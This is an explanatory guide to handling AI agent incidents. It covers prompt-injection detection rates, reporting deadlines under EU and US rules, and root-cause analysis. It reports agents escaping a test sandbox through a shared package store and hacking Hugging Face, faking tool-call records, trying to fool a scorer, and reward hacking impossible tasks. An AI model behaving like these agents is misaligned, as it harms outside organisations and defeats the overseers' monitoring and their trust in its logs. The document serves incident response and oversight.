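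Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that the security company Forcepoint found ten malicious injections with aims such as financial fraud and theft of access keys. Forcepoint's researcher considers a browser assistant that can only summarise pages low-risk, and says the impact grows with an agent's privileges. This is a good reason to investigate a suspicious line in the invoice agent's PDF more urgently than the same line in a document that a chatbot summarised.

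Both large scans produced many false alarms. Of the 27,860 phrases that Khodayari and colleagues matched in the general crawl, 12,075 (43%) were real injections. The others were in places such as tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection. Google also found that most simple matches were harmless, so it used an AI model to judge the intent of each passage and had people check the results.

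Because injections are rare, even an accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms, as the monitor of tool calls did. At the rate that Khodayari and colleagues measured, about 8 in a million pages contain a real injection. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pages would raise about 10,000 false alarms over the same million. Even if injections were ten times more common, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real. Here too, a deployer should rank alerts by their possible consequences, starting with text that an agent read shortly before a payment, a deletion or a message to an outsider.

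Missed injections are harder to count. In Khodayari and colleagues' summarising trials, closed-source models pointed out the injection 25.1% of the time and small open models 4.8%. Nobody had asked the models to look for injections, so a dedicated detector might do much better, but a deployer can't rely on an agent to mention one unprompted. In six trials, the model identified the malicious instruction and followed it anyway, so a deployer who sees a warning in an agent's output should investigate what the agent did next.

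## Telling affected parties, suppliers and regulators

The invoice firm has to decide whom to tell about the email to Harlow and the changed bank details, and it may have to tell some people before it finishes investigating.

### Who needs to hear what

The firm should tell Harlow first, because Harlow can limit the damage. Its bookkeeper needs to know what the agent did to Harlow's records, what the firm has fixed and what she should check herself. She doesn't need a trace. A company whose systems an agent has broken into needs far more detail, and the federal guidance of October 2026 recommends giving that company's responders timelines and transcripts. According to National Law Review, the guidance also recommends notifying companies whose systems the agent exploited on the way to its final target. A deployer can easily miss these companies, since they may appear only in the middle of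 the trace.

The supplier of the model or tool needs the technical evidence from the investigation. Suppliers also find faults that affect all their deployers, so the contract should set how quickly each side must tell the other about a problem.

Customers who were not involved in the incident rarely need to be notified, unless the same fault may have affected them too. For example, an agent that invented a refund policy for one customer may have done the same for others.

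Regulators need enough information to judge whether a law applies and whether anyone else is at risk. The public usually hears last, because most publication is voluntary. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test. Google disclosed this publicly nearly two months later, and only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

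A company may also tell different audiences different things. In early September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and that OpenAI had chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). But a European Commission spokesman confirmed in ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki. He would not say when, so OpenAI may have filed it only after the press coverage. OpenAI has since begun publishing regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour.

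### Four times to record

An incident record should state when the event occurred, when somebody detected it, when the firm decided what it was, and when the firm notified each party. A single figure for the delay would not show which step was slow. Of the 81 days between the false tip to the Philadelphia police and Anthropic's notice to them, 72 passed before detection and nine after it, so faster paperwork could have shortened the delay by nine days at most.

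The time limit for reporting an incident starts at different points under different laws. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), it starts when an organisation becomes aware of a personal data breach. Under California's SB 53, it starts when an incident is discovered. Under US securities rules, it starts when the company decides that an incident is material, meaning important to investors, and the company must make that decision without unreasonable delay.

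A company that takes a year to notice an incident can still meet all of these deadlines, because none of them starts when the incident occurs. Companies therefore have to measure their detection delay separately.

### Duties and deadlines in December 2026

| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | Waits for the high-risk rules (December 2027 and August 2028) |
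| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay | EU AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | In force |
| General-purpose AI Code of Practice | Developers that signed it | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | First report in 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type (5 for a cybersecurity breach) | EU AI Office | In use; voluntary |
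| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Much the same as California's | 72 hours | New York State | From the start of 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | Much the same as California's | 72 hours | Illinois state authorities | From the start of 2027 |
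| GDPR | Any organisation that decides how to use personal data | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours; people at high risk, without undue delay | Data protection authority; the people at high risk | In force |
| US state breach laws | Companies that hold certain personal information | Exposure of that information | Differs by state | The people concerned, and sometimes regulators | In force in all 50 states |
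| US securities rules | Public companies | Material cybersecurity incident | Four business days after deciding it is material | Investors, through a public filing | In force |
| CIRCIA | Larger companies in 16 critical sectors | Substantial cyber incident; ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours | CISA | Final rule pending |

The AI Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 puts the reporting duty on providers (Latham & Watkins, 2025). Deployers have a smaller duty under Article 26. If they identify a serious incident in a high-risk system, they must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority.

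Older guides give the wrong start date for Article 73. Jones Walker (2025) and the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) give August 2026 because they predate the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk rules. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act from those rules, so a provider with a system already in use should ask a lawyer to confirm the date.

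Financial firms in the EU already report major computer incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. According to A&O Shearman, the draft guidance would require a further report under Article 73 of the AI Act only when an incident involving the firms' AI systems affects fundamental rights, as with discriminatory loan decisions.

California's threshold is much higher than a layperson might expect. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident involves one of the following:

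- tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

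Fischer and Presta think no agent breakout so far has clearly met this threshold. New York and Illinois will shorten the deadline but use essentially the same definition, so they will only speed up reports of the same few events.

### What Washington is preparing

No general federal law requires American AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, according to a Reuters explainer that CNA published in September 2026. In October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, declared that AI companies must report and remedy incidents. It called this a national security duty and said it was not voluntary. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the announcement included no known way to check compliance and no penalties.

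President Trump created the task force on 4 October and gave it 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to make recommendations. Its head, Jay Clayton, cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Hoefer notes that the task force has put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a reporting process.

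The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) is closer to taking effect and will reach many more deployers. MeriTalk (2026) reports that CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October and that it was still under review on 11 November. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). It will generally cover companies in 16 sectors, including financial services, energy and health care, unless they count as small businesses. It could apply to an agent's error even if no attacker is involved, because the proposed rule would require companies to report events that jeopardise information or systems "without lawful authority" and have substantial effects. CISA has not published the final text, so deployers should check the definitions when it does.

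Companies can already report voluntarily to CISA, which introduced a more detailed form on 9 November. Its new questions cover malware, hacking techniques and insider threats, and use a standard vocabulary for attackers' behaviour. A deployer whose agent deleted a database by mistake will have trouble answering some of them. For control incidents and near-misses, the federal guidance suggests a further voluntary report to NIST's AI centre and the NSA once the company has met its legal duties. That second report should focus on what the agent did without permission and why.

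### A spreadsheet sent to the wrong firm

Suppose the invoice firm is in Ireland. On Monday at 10:00 its agent emails a spreadsheet to Marlow Ltd instead of Harlow. The spreadsheet contains the names, home addresses and bank details of 300 self-employed customers. On Tuesday at 16:00 someone at Marlow sends the email back and asks what it is.

None of the AI laws in the table requires the firm to report the leak, whatever its size. Article 73 would not apply even after 2027, because the firm is a deployer and an agent that chases invoices is not normally a high-risk system. Article 55, the Code of Practice and the three state laws bind the developers of powerful models.

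The GDPR does apply, whether a person or an agent sent the email. It defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to accidental or unlawful loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, among other things. Guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, includes almost the same example. The organisation becomes aware of the breach when an outsider reports receiving someone's data by mistake and supplies evidence. The firm therefore has until Friday at 16:00 to notify the Irish regulator.

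The firm can skip this notice only if the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk, which would be hard to argue when strangers have the bank details. If the risk is high, the firm must also tell the 300 customers without undue delay. A credible assurance from Marlow that it has deleted the file would lower the risk, but the firm would have to decide how far to trust that assurance. The firm must document the breach whatever it decides.

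The firm may not know by Friday why the agent chose the wrong address. The GDPR lets it report in stages, so it can describe the data, the number of people affected, the likely consequences and the steps taken so far, and explain the cause later. The firm has the same duty to report if injected text caused the agent to choose that address.

The firm should also tell the agent's supplier, since other customers' agents may be confusing similar names too. Any duty to do so would come from the contract.

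An American firm that leaked the same spreadsheet could have different reporting duties. All 50 states have breach laws, but many cover only certain combinations of data, such as a name with an account number and its password. A public company would also have to consider whether the leak was material to investors, though a leak of 300 records rarely would be.

These rules apply less clearly to the other failures at the invoice firm. Deleting customers' records can be a personal data breach, because the GDPR covers loss of data as well as disclosure. A false statement such as "We have refunded £480" normally triggers none of these reporting deadlines, even if the customer loses money by relying on it.

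### The Hugging Face breach in Brussels and Sacramento

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 31 July, European Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before these became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Two days later, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models.

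The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes such requests as legally binding and as a preliminary step to formal proceedings. A developer can be fined for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. One set of requests asked about security, testing by outside experts and the monitoring of models already on the market.

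The Commission considered the voluntary disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, which draws on Euronews. On 6 November the AI Office asked both companies more specific questions about how many incidents had occurred and which of them had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had filed reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

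When a developer reports incidents one at a time, a regulator who receives three reports cannot tell whether the developer searched all its runs and found three incidents, or noticed three without searching. Each report should therefore state the scope of any search.

OpenAI and Anthropic replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office has already opened an investigation, but a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information". The Commission has not found a breach of the Act or imposed a fine, which could reach 3% of a company's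 worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The first of two legal questions for the Commission would be whether OpenAI had to report the breach at all. Fischer and Presta point out that the breach arguably caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they do not bind courts. The Code of Practice also counts them, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it, so OpenAI had at least promised to report such events.

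It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model that is still being tested, because it exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this question in October. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* answered that the Act begins to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Article 55 partly supports this reading, because it requires providers to assess risks from developing their models as well as from selling them. But no court has ruled on this reading, and under it the duty to report depends on where an escaped agent goes.

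The Hugging Face breach was one of the most widely discussed agent incidents of the year, but California officials said it did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI. This is unsurprising, because most of the state's definition of a reportable incident concerns deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm.

### OpenAI's late notice to Australia

OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach of the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach, then emailed a general public inbox. The agent's activity had therefore gone undetected for roughly eight weeks.

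OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its own investigation. The delay, though understandable as an attempt to be accurate, also harms accuracy because the affected organisation may be deleting the logs that would show what happened. If the portal's operator kept logs for only 30 days, it would have lost its records of the breach long before the email arrived.

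A first notice can be short and still be useful:

> On 3 October our AI agent sent requests to your server without authorisation. We have stopped it. We do not yet know whether it read or changed any data. Please preserve your logs from 1 October. You can reach our incident team at any hour on this number.

The sender should find the right recipient before an incident, at least for organisations its agents often deal with. Many websites publish a security contact, and most countries have a national computer emergency response team that can pass on a message. If the only address is a general inbox, somebody should telephone as well and keep trying until a person confirms receipt. The incident record should give the times of both sending and confirmation.

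### GovAI's proposals and the case for near-misses

GovAI's September brief makes seven recommendations to policymakers, and these cases support most of them. It recommends extending mandatory reporting to near-misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The first change would lower thresholds like California's, and the second would settle the dispute in Brussels about models under test. GovAI also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses, because the EU's rules do not require them.

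Under two more proposals, on evidence, developers would have to make it easier to attribute an agent to its operator, and lawmakers would specify which data developers must preserve. Attribution mattered on the German wiki, where outside researchers had to work out that 14,666 edits came from 3,103 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The remaining recommendations are to test safe harbours for early, candid reports and to require developers to plan their repairs, with the authorities following up and lessons shared across the industry.

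The argument for reporting near-misses is partly arithmetical. Suppose that a weak control fails repeatedly, and that each failure has a 1 in 40 chance of causing harm. The chance that 20 failures in a row cause none is:

`(39/40)^20 ≈ 0.60`

After 20 failures of this control, a regulator would probably have no reports under a law that covers only harm, but could have up to 20 under one that also covers near-misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near-misses as incidents in its working definition. It also examines nine case studies from safety-critical industries and discusses how mandatory thresholds can work alongside voluntary channels.

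Near-misses are much harder to define than injuries. Almost any refused tool call could conceivably have led to harm, and a large developer may have millions of them. A workable reporting duty might require individual reports only when luck, or a control designed for something else, prevented serious harm. Developers could report the rest as quarterly counts by type.

### Burden, security and legal exposure

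Mondaq's *Last Call For Public Comment On DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* lists duplicate reporting, short timelines, record-keeping and broad scope among industry's concerns about CIRCIA. The concern about duplication is justified, because a hospital whose agent exposes patients' records could owe notices to patients, a health regulator, state authorities and, eventually, CISA. The proposed CIRCIA rule would reduce the duplication by excusing companies that report to another federal agency with which CISA has an information-sharing agreement. A deployer can reduce the duplicated work further by writing every notice from one dated sheet of confirmed facts, which also keeps the notices consistent.

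Reports can also create security risks if they reveal a flaw before anyone has fixed it. OpenAI's agents, for example, used a previously unknown flaw to reach Hugging Face. The affected firm and the software's maker need the technical details immediately, but the public can wait for them. The risk is a poor reason to tell the public nothing, since a notice can describe what happened and who may be affected without explaining how to repeat it.

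Legal exposure is the hardest objection to answer. In the United States, lawyers try to protect internal findings through privilege, which lets a client keep certain communications with its lawyers out of court. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* advises companies to assess events within a privileged investigation. The federal guidance does not address privilege. National Law Review recommends that lawyers direct investigations and after-action reports where appropriate.

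Privilege can protect a memo to a lawyer, but the underlying facts and ordinary logs generally remain open to discovery, the process in which each side of a lawsuit demands evidence from the other. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, even though its lawyers had helped commission it. The court found that the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. Heavy use of privilege also slows learning, because the engineers who could prevent a repeat may never see the findings. It is sensible to keep the factual timeline and the list of repairs as ordinary business records, and to reserve privilege for legal advice about them.

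The Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This gives companies some protection, but a claimant could still try to use the facts in the report as evidence. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes laws that would go further by shielding companies from liability arising from their participation in a reporting scheme. Lawmakers would have to keep this protection narrow, or a company could use a prompt report to avoid compensating the people its agent had harmed.

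Staying silent also carries legal risk. According to the explainer on CNA, the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that conceals known dangers while misrepresenting the safety of its AI systems. If the press or a victim later reveals the incident, the company will have to explain both the failure and why it did not disclose it.

### When several systems share the fault

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the Commission's draft guidelines on Article 73 for assuming that one system causes each incident. Their example is Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to each other and raised prices without anyone coordinating them. Each algorithm's provider could truthfully have said that its own system worked as designed.

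The same could happen between the invoice firm and Harlow. Suppose the firm's agent resends a reminder whenever it finds no payment, and Harlow's agent pays every reminder that matches an open order. If payments take two days to appear, Harlow could pay one invoice several times. Each agent's trace would show it following its instructions, and neither firm would find the cause without the other's records.

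Fernández Ashman and colleagues also object that the draft ties reporting to a single occurrence, so harm that builds up through many small steps may never trigger a report. They want the guidelines to cover interactions between systems and cumulative harm. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't settle who should file the report when five providers each hold part of the evidence. One answer would be to require a report from any provider with reason to think its system contributed, and let the authority combine the reports.

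Their third objection, that outsiders had no structured way to report, has since weakened. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three channels that the AI Office now runs. One lets people with inside knowledge report anonymously, and another lets companies that build on someone else's model complain about its provider. The third is open to the general public, but it requires complainants to identify themselves and excludes complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers, including the duty to report serious incidents.

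## Finding the cause and checking the fix

A firm needs to know why its agent failed before it can choose a repair, though it can send most of its notices sooner. If it gets the cause wrong, it will change something that worked and restart an agent that still has the fault.

### Three levels of cause

Ezell and colleagues borrow from fields such as aviation, where investigators look for a chain of causes behind an accident, not just the last person's mistake. They sort the causes of an agent's failure into three groups.

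- System factors stay the same from run to run. They include the training data and methods, the system prompt and the harness.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular run. They include how clear the task was, which tools the agent had and what information it received.
- Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handled the task. The agent may miss relevant input (observation), misjudge what it means (understanding), pick a poor course of action (decision-making), or pick a good one and carry it out badly (action execution).

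System and contextual factors lead to the cognitive error, which comes just before the harm. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" for visible flaws in an agent's output or behaviour, without assuming that the agent has a human-like mind.

Suppose an employee asks an AI purchasing agent for 10 toner cartridges, and 100 arrive. The agent entered 10 on the supplier's order form, where the quantity is the number of packs, and each pack holds 10 cartridges.

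| Level | What an investigator might find | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| System | The standing instructions tell the agent to finish every order without asking questions | Let it ask when a pack size is unclear |
| System | The harness never compares the units ordered with the units requested | Block orders that don't match |
| Context | The tool's description doesn't say that "quantity" means packs | Rename the field and show the total number of units |
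| Observation | The pack size was at the end of a long page, and the agent never mentioned it | Put the pack size beside the price |
| Understanding | The agent wrote "pack of 10" but treated the field as single cartridges | Add a worked example to the tool's instructions |
| Decision | The agent wrote that the field was ambiguous, and ordered anyway | Require approval for ambiguous orders |
| Action | The agent wrote that it needed one pack, then entered 10 | Have ordinary code calculate the number of packs |

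Several of these causes can be true at once. For each one, the investigator should ask whether the order would have been right without it. The harness check is the best first repair because it would have stopped this order whichever cognitive error the agent made, though it would still leave a confusing field for the next agent. The weakest repair would be a line in the system prompt telling the agent to read pack sizes carefully.

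The records a firm keeps affect which causes it can find. Ezell and colleagues link change logs to system factors and tool documentation to contextual factors, while the model's reasoning and outputs can help identify causes at all three levels. For example, if a field name in a tool's description led the agent to make a mistake, a firm that saved the conversation but not the description will see the mistake and may never notice the field name.

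Ezell and colleagues' three-level framework has no separate place for the deployer's management, although the aviation scheme they cite has four levels, including poor supervision and organisational influences. Someone at the firm let the agent spend money without a limit, and an investigator should ask who decided that and what they knew at the time.

### What reasoning text can establish

Some errors in the table differ only in what the agent wrote before placing the order. If it wrote "pack of 10", the investigator can rule out a missed observation. If it wrote nothing about packs, it may still have noticed them, because a model can use information without mentioning it.

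Ezell and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues that demonstrated this. The researchers arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the correct answer was always option A. The models then favoured A on new questions, and their written explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

Those models are old, and more recent evidence comes from the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that the agents wrote openly about cheating. Many were inclined to falsify the record of their actions, but they didn't seem inclined to falsify their reasoning. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on reasoning text.

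This is encouraging for investigators, but it doesn't measure how faithful the reasoning was. A reviewer who looks for deception by reading an agent's reasoning will find only the deception the agent wrote down.

An agent can also be sincere in its reasoning text and still be wrong. The agents wrote at length about an automated scorer that would read their transcripts and disqualify cheats, but as far as METR could establish, OpenAI had not set up any such check. When the text suggests a cause, an investigator can test it by changing that factor and rerunning the case, as in the replays with and without an injected passage.

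### Can a model find the faulty step?

A long trace takes hours to read, so researchers have tried using AI models to find where a run went wrong. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the task as predicting the earliest step whose error ultimately caused the failure. People mark this step, e, in a failed run, and the model predicts a step ê. Step accuracy is the probability that ê = e. Agent accuracy, for teams of agents, requires only that the predicted step belongs to the right agent.

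Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, tested three ways of using a model to find which agent and which step caused a failure: showing it the whole trace, going through one step at a time, and repeatedly halving the trace to narrow the search. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes a matching set of 184 failed runs by two multi-agent systems that used GPT-4o. In the original Who&When results, the best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, but the best method for finding the step was right only 14.2% of the time. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) calls the step-level results "miserable".

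The TRAIL benchmark, also from 2025, has 148 traces in which people marked 841 errors. Models have to find and classify each error, and the best one scored about 11% on both tasks combined. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) cites TRAIL as evidence that models were poor at automated debugging.

Newer methods trace how steps depend on each other. In the toner case, the wrong quantity would appear in the order, the confirmation email and the agent's summary, but the agent introduced it only in the order. *FALAT* (2026) separates steps that introduce an error from steps that inherit it, then assesses whether correcting a suspected step would have been enough for the task to succeed. *DeFA* (October 2026) maps how events depend on each other and how a failure spreads. On Who&When, it beat seven other methods with each of three underlying models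 and raised step accuracy by 7.6 to 9.8 percentage points. The gain is useful, but from a low starting point it could still leave most answers wrong.

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that people's labels for the decisive step in a failure are costly and often ambiguous. For example, two experts could reasonably disagree about whether the toner order went wrong when the agent read the catalogue or when it filled in the form.

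These benchmarks also cover only part of an investigator's job. They use runs that failed at their task, but an agent can complete its task and still delete something it shouldn't have. A step number also shows only where the agent made its error, not what caused it, such as a confusing field or a missing check.

It therefore makes sense to ask a model for several candidate steps and test each one. DoVer, a method described in *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair*, changes the state of a run at a suspected point and checks whether the failure disappears. For the toner order, an investigator could rewrite the catalogue text to put the pack size beside the price, then rerun the agent from the suspected step.

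### The Hugging Face breach

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit known software flaws. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (the processes that handle uploaded datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to autonomous agents, but the company could not name the model. OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on 19 July. The next day, the two companies found that they had been tracing the same stolen credentials.

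| Investigator | Main records | Main questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | More than 17,000 logged actions by the intruder | What did the intruder do and reach? |
| OpenAI | Its own systems, test runs and training runs | How did the agents get out, why did they behave this way, and what should change? |
| METR and Redwood Research | About 1,300 transcripts with reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files | What did the agents do, how did they cooperate, and what did they write about why? |

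#### Causes at every level

The records point to causes at every level of the framework. The most important contextual factor was that some tasks were apparently impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700). This fits the reasoning that METR read, but it doesn't prove that impossible tasks caused the breach, since agents also worked longer on hard tasks.

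The system factors arose in training. OpenAI found earlier runs in which an agent faced with a broken or impossible task hacked into parts of its environment to get round it, and the training process rewarded the agent for the result. This behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model in the breach. The agents also made poor decisions, as the framework defines them. METR found that they recognised the attack was outside their task but joined anyway because they expected it to help the group.

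OpenAI's management also had chances to stop the incident. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run using the package store to pass messages. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some signals could have triggered an earlier response.

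#### Where the accounts differ

The investigators disagree about the agents' motive. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later account in which Hugging Face treats the whole intrusion as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI takes a similar view in its report. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They had already found a way to work out the answers, but believed the scorer would reject answers they had not obtained properly.

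METR's explanation is better supported because METR could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face could see only their actions. Some agents downloaded private test files, so both motives were probably present. The motive affects the fix, because hiding the solutions better would do little to stop agents that already have the answers and are trying to fool a scorer.

The reports also differ on whether the agents altered the evidence. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which agents had faked the record of a tool call. All the cases it found were small tests. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. The two statements may refer to different logs, but neither report resolves the conflict. Checking the trace against the receiving systems' logs matters most when the agent could access the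 software that runs its tools.

#### What the scope left out

Three researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They agreed to answer seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all of their transcripts came from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI responded. It also excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure.

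OpenAI's report covers several of these subjects, but METR did not check its claims about them. CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI hired, helped validate key findings. The outside researchers couldn't run the model behind most of the attack, so they couldn't test their explanations by replaying its runs. They also don't know why many of the agents suddenly stopped early on 12 July.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted in the text. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected to the terms and called for the access and editorial independence that American transport accident investigators have. The limits on questions and on access to the model probably weakened the investigation more than the redactions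 did. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

#### Models as investigators

Nobody could have read all this material in the time available, so METR used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse it. The model wrote more than a thousand pages. In one case it missed a large amount of data for a chart, and in another it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators.

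Hugging Face also used AI models, and says they did in hours what would usually have taken days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process real attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in-house. A deployer should choose and test such a model before an incident, preferably one from a different developer than the agent's. People should check the model's main findings against the original records.

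### Checking a fix

OpenAI had already repaired the package store once. On 5 July its responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders rebuilt the store, blocked the known routes and removed a shared password from new runs. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July an agent reached the internet. Agents then used a different flaw to continue.

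The repair closed specific routes but left the impossible tasks, the trained habits and the shared store in place. OpenAI also writes that the message board's existence and significance were not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. Confirming that the old route is closed is therefore not enough to check a fix.

1. Reproduce the failure without the fix. If the team can't make the old agent fail in the test, a clean run with the new one proves nothing.
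2. Replay the same case with the fix, many times.
3. Test variants. For the toner order, these should include packs of six, cartons that contain several packs, and an item sold singly. They should also include a genuine request for 100 cartridges, to check that the fix doesn't block good orders.
4. Confirm that the monitor would now fire. In an isolated copy, the team turns the fix off, lets the bad order go to a mock supplier, and checks that an alert reaches the person on duty. With the fix on, the bad order may never get far enough to test the monitor.

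OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is useful evidence, but OpenAI ran the check after studying the incident, and its report gives no false-alarm rate. An alert did go off on 27 June, and people let the run continue. Tests of the monitoring should therefore include how the person on duty responds to an alert.

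#### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the repaired agent still fails in a fraction p of runs. The chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

`(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n`

This is called the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The approximation works well for more than about 30 runs, and the table gives exact values.

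| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 60 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%. An agent that places 2,000 orders a month could pass that test and still get up to about 100 of them wrong. A single failure in the 60 runs would raise that upper limit to nearly 8%. Three blocked attempts, as in OpenAI's rebuilt store, are too few to rule out a high failure rate.

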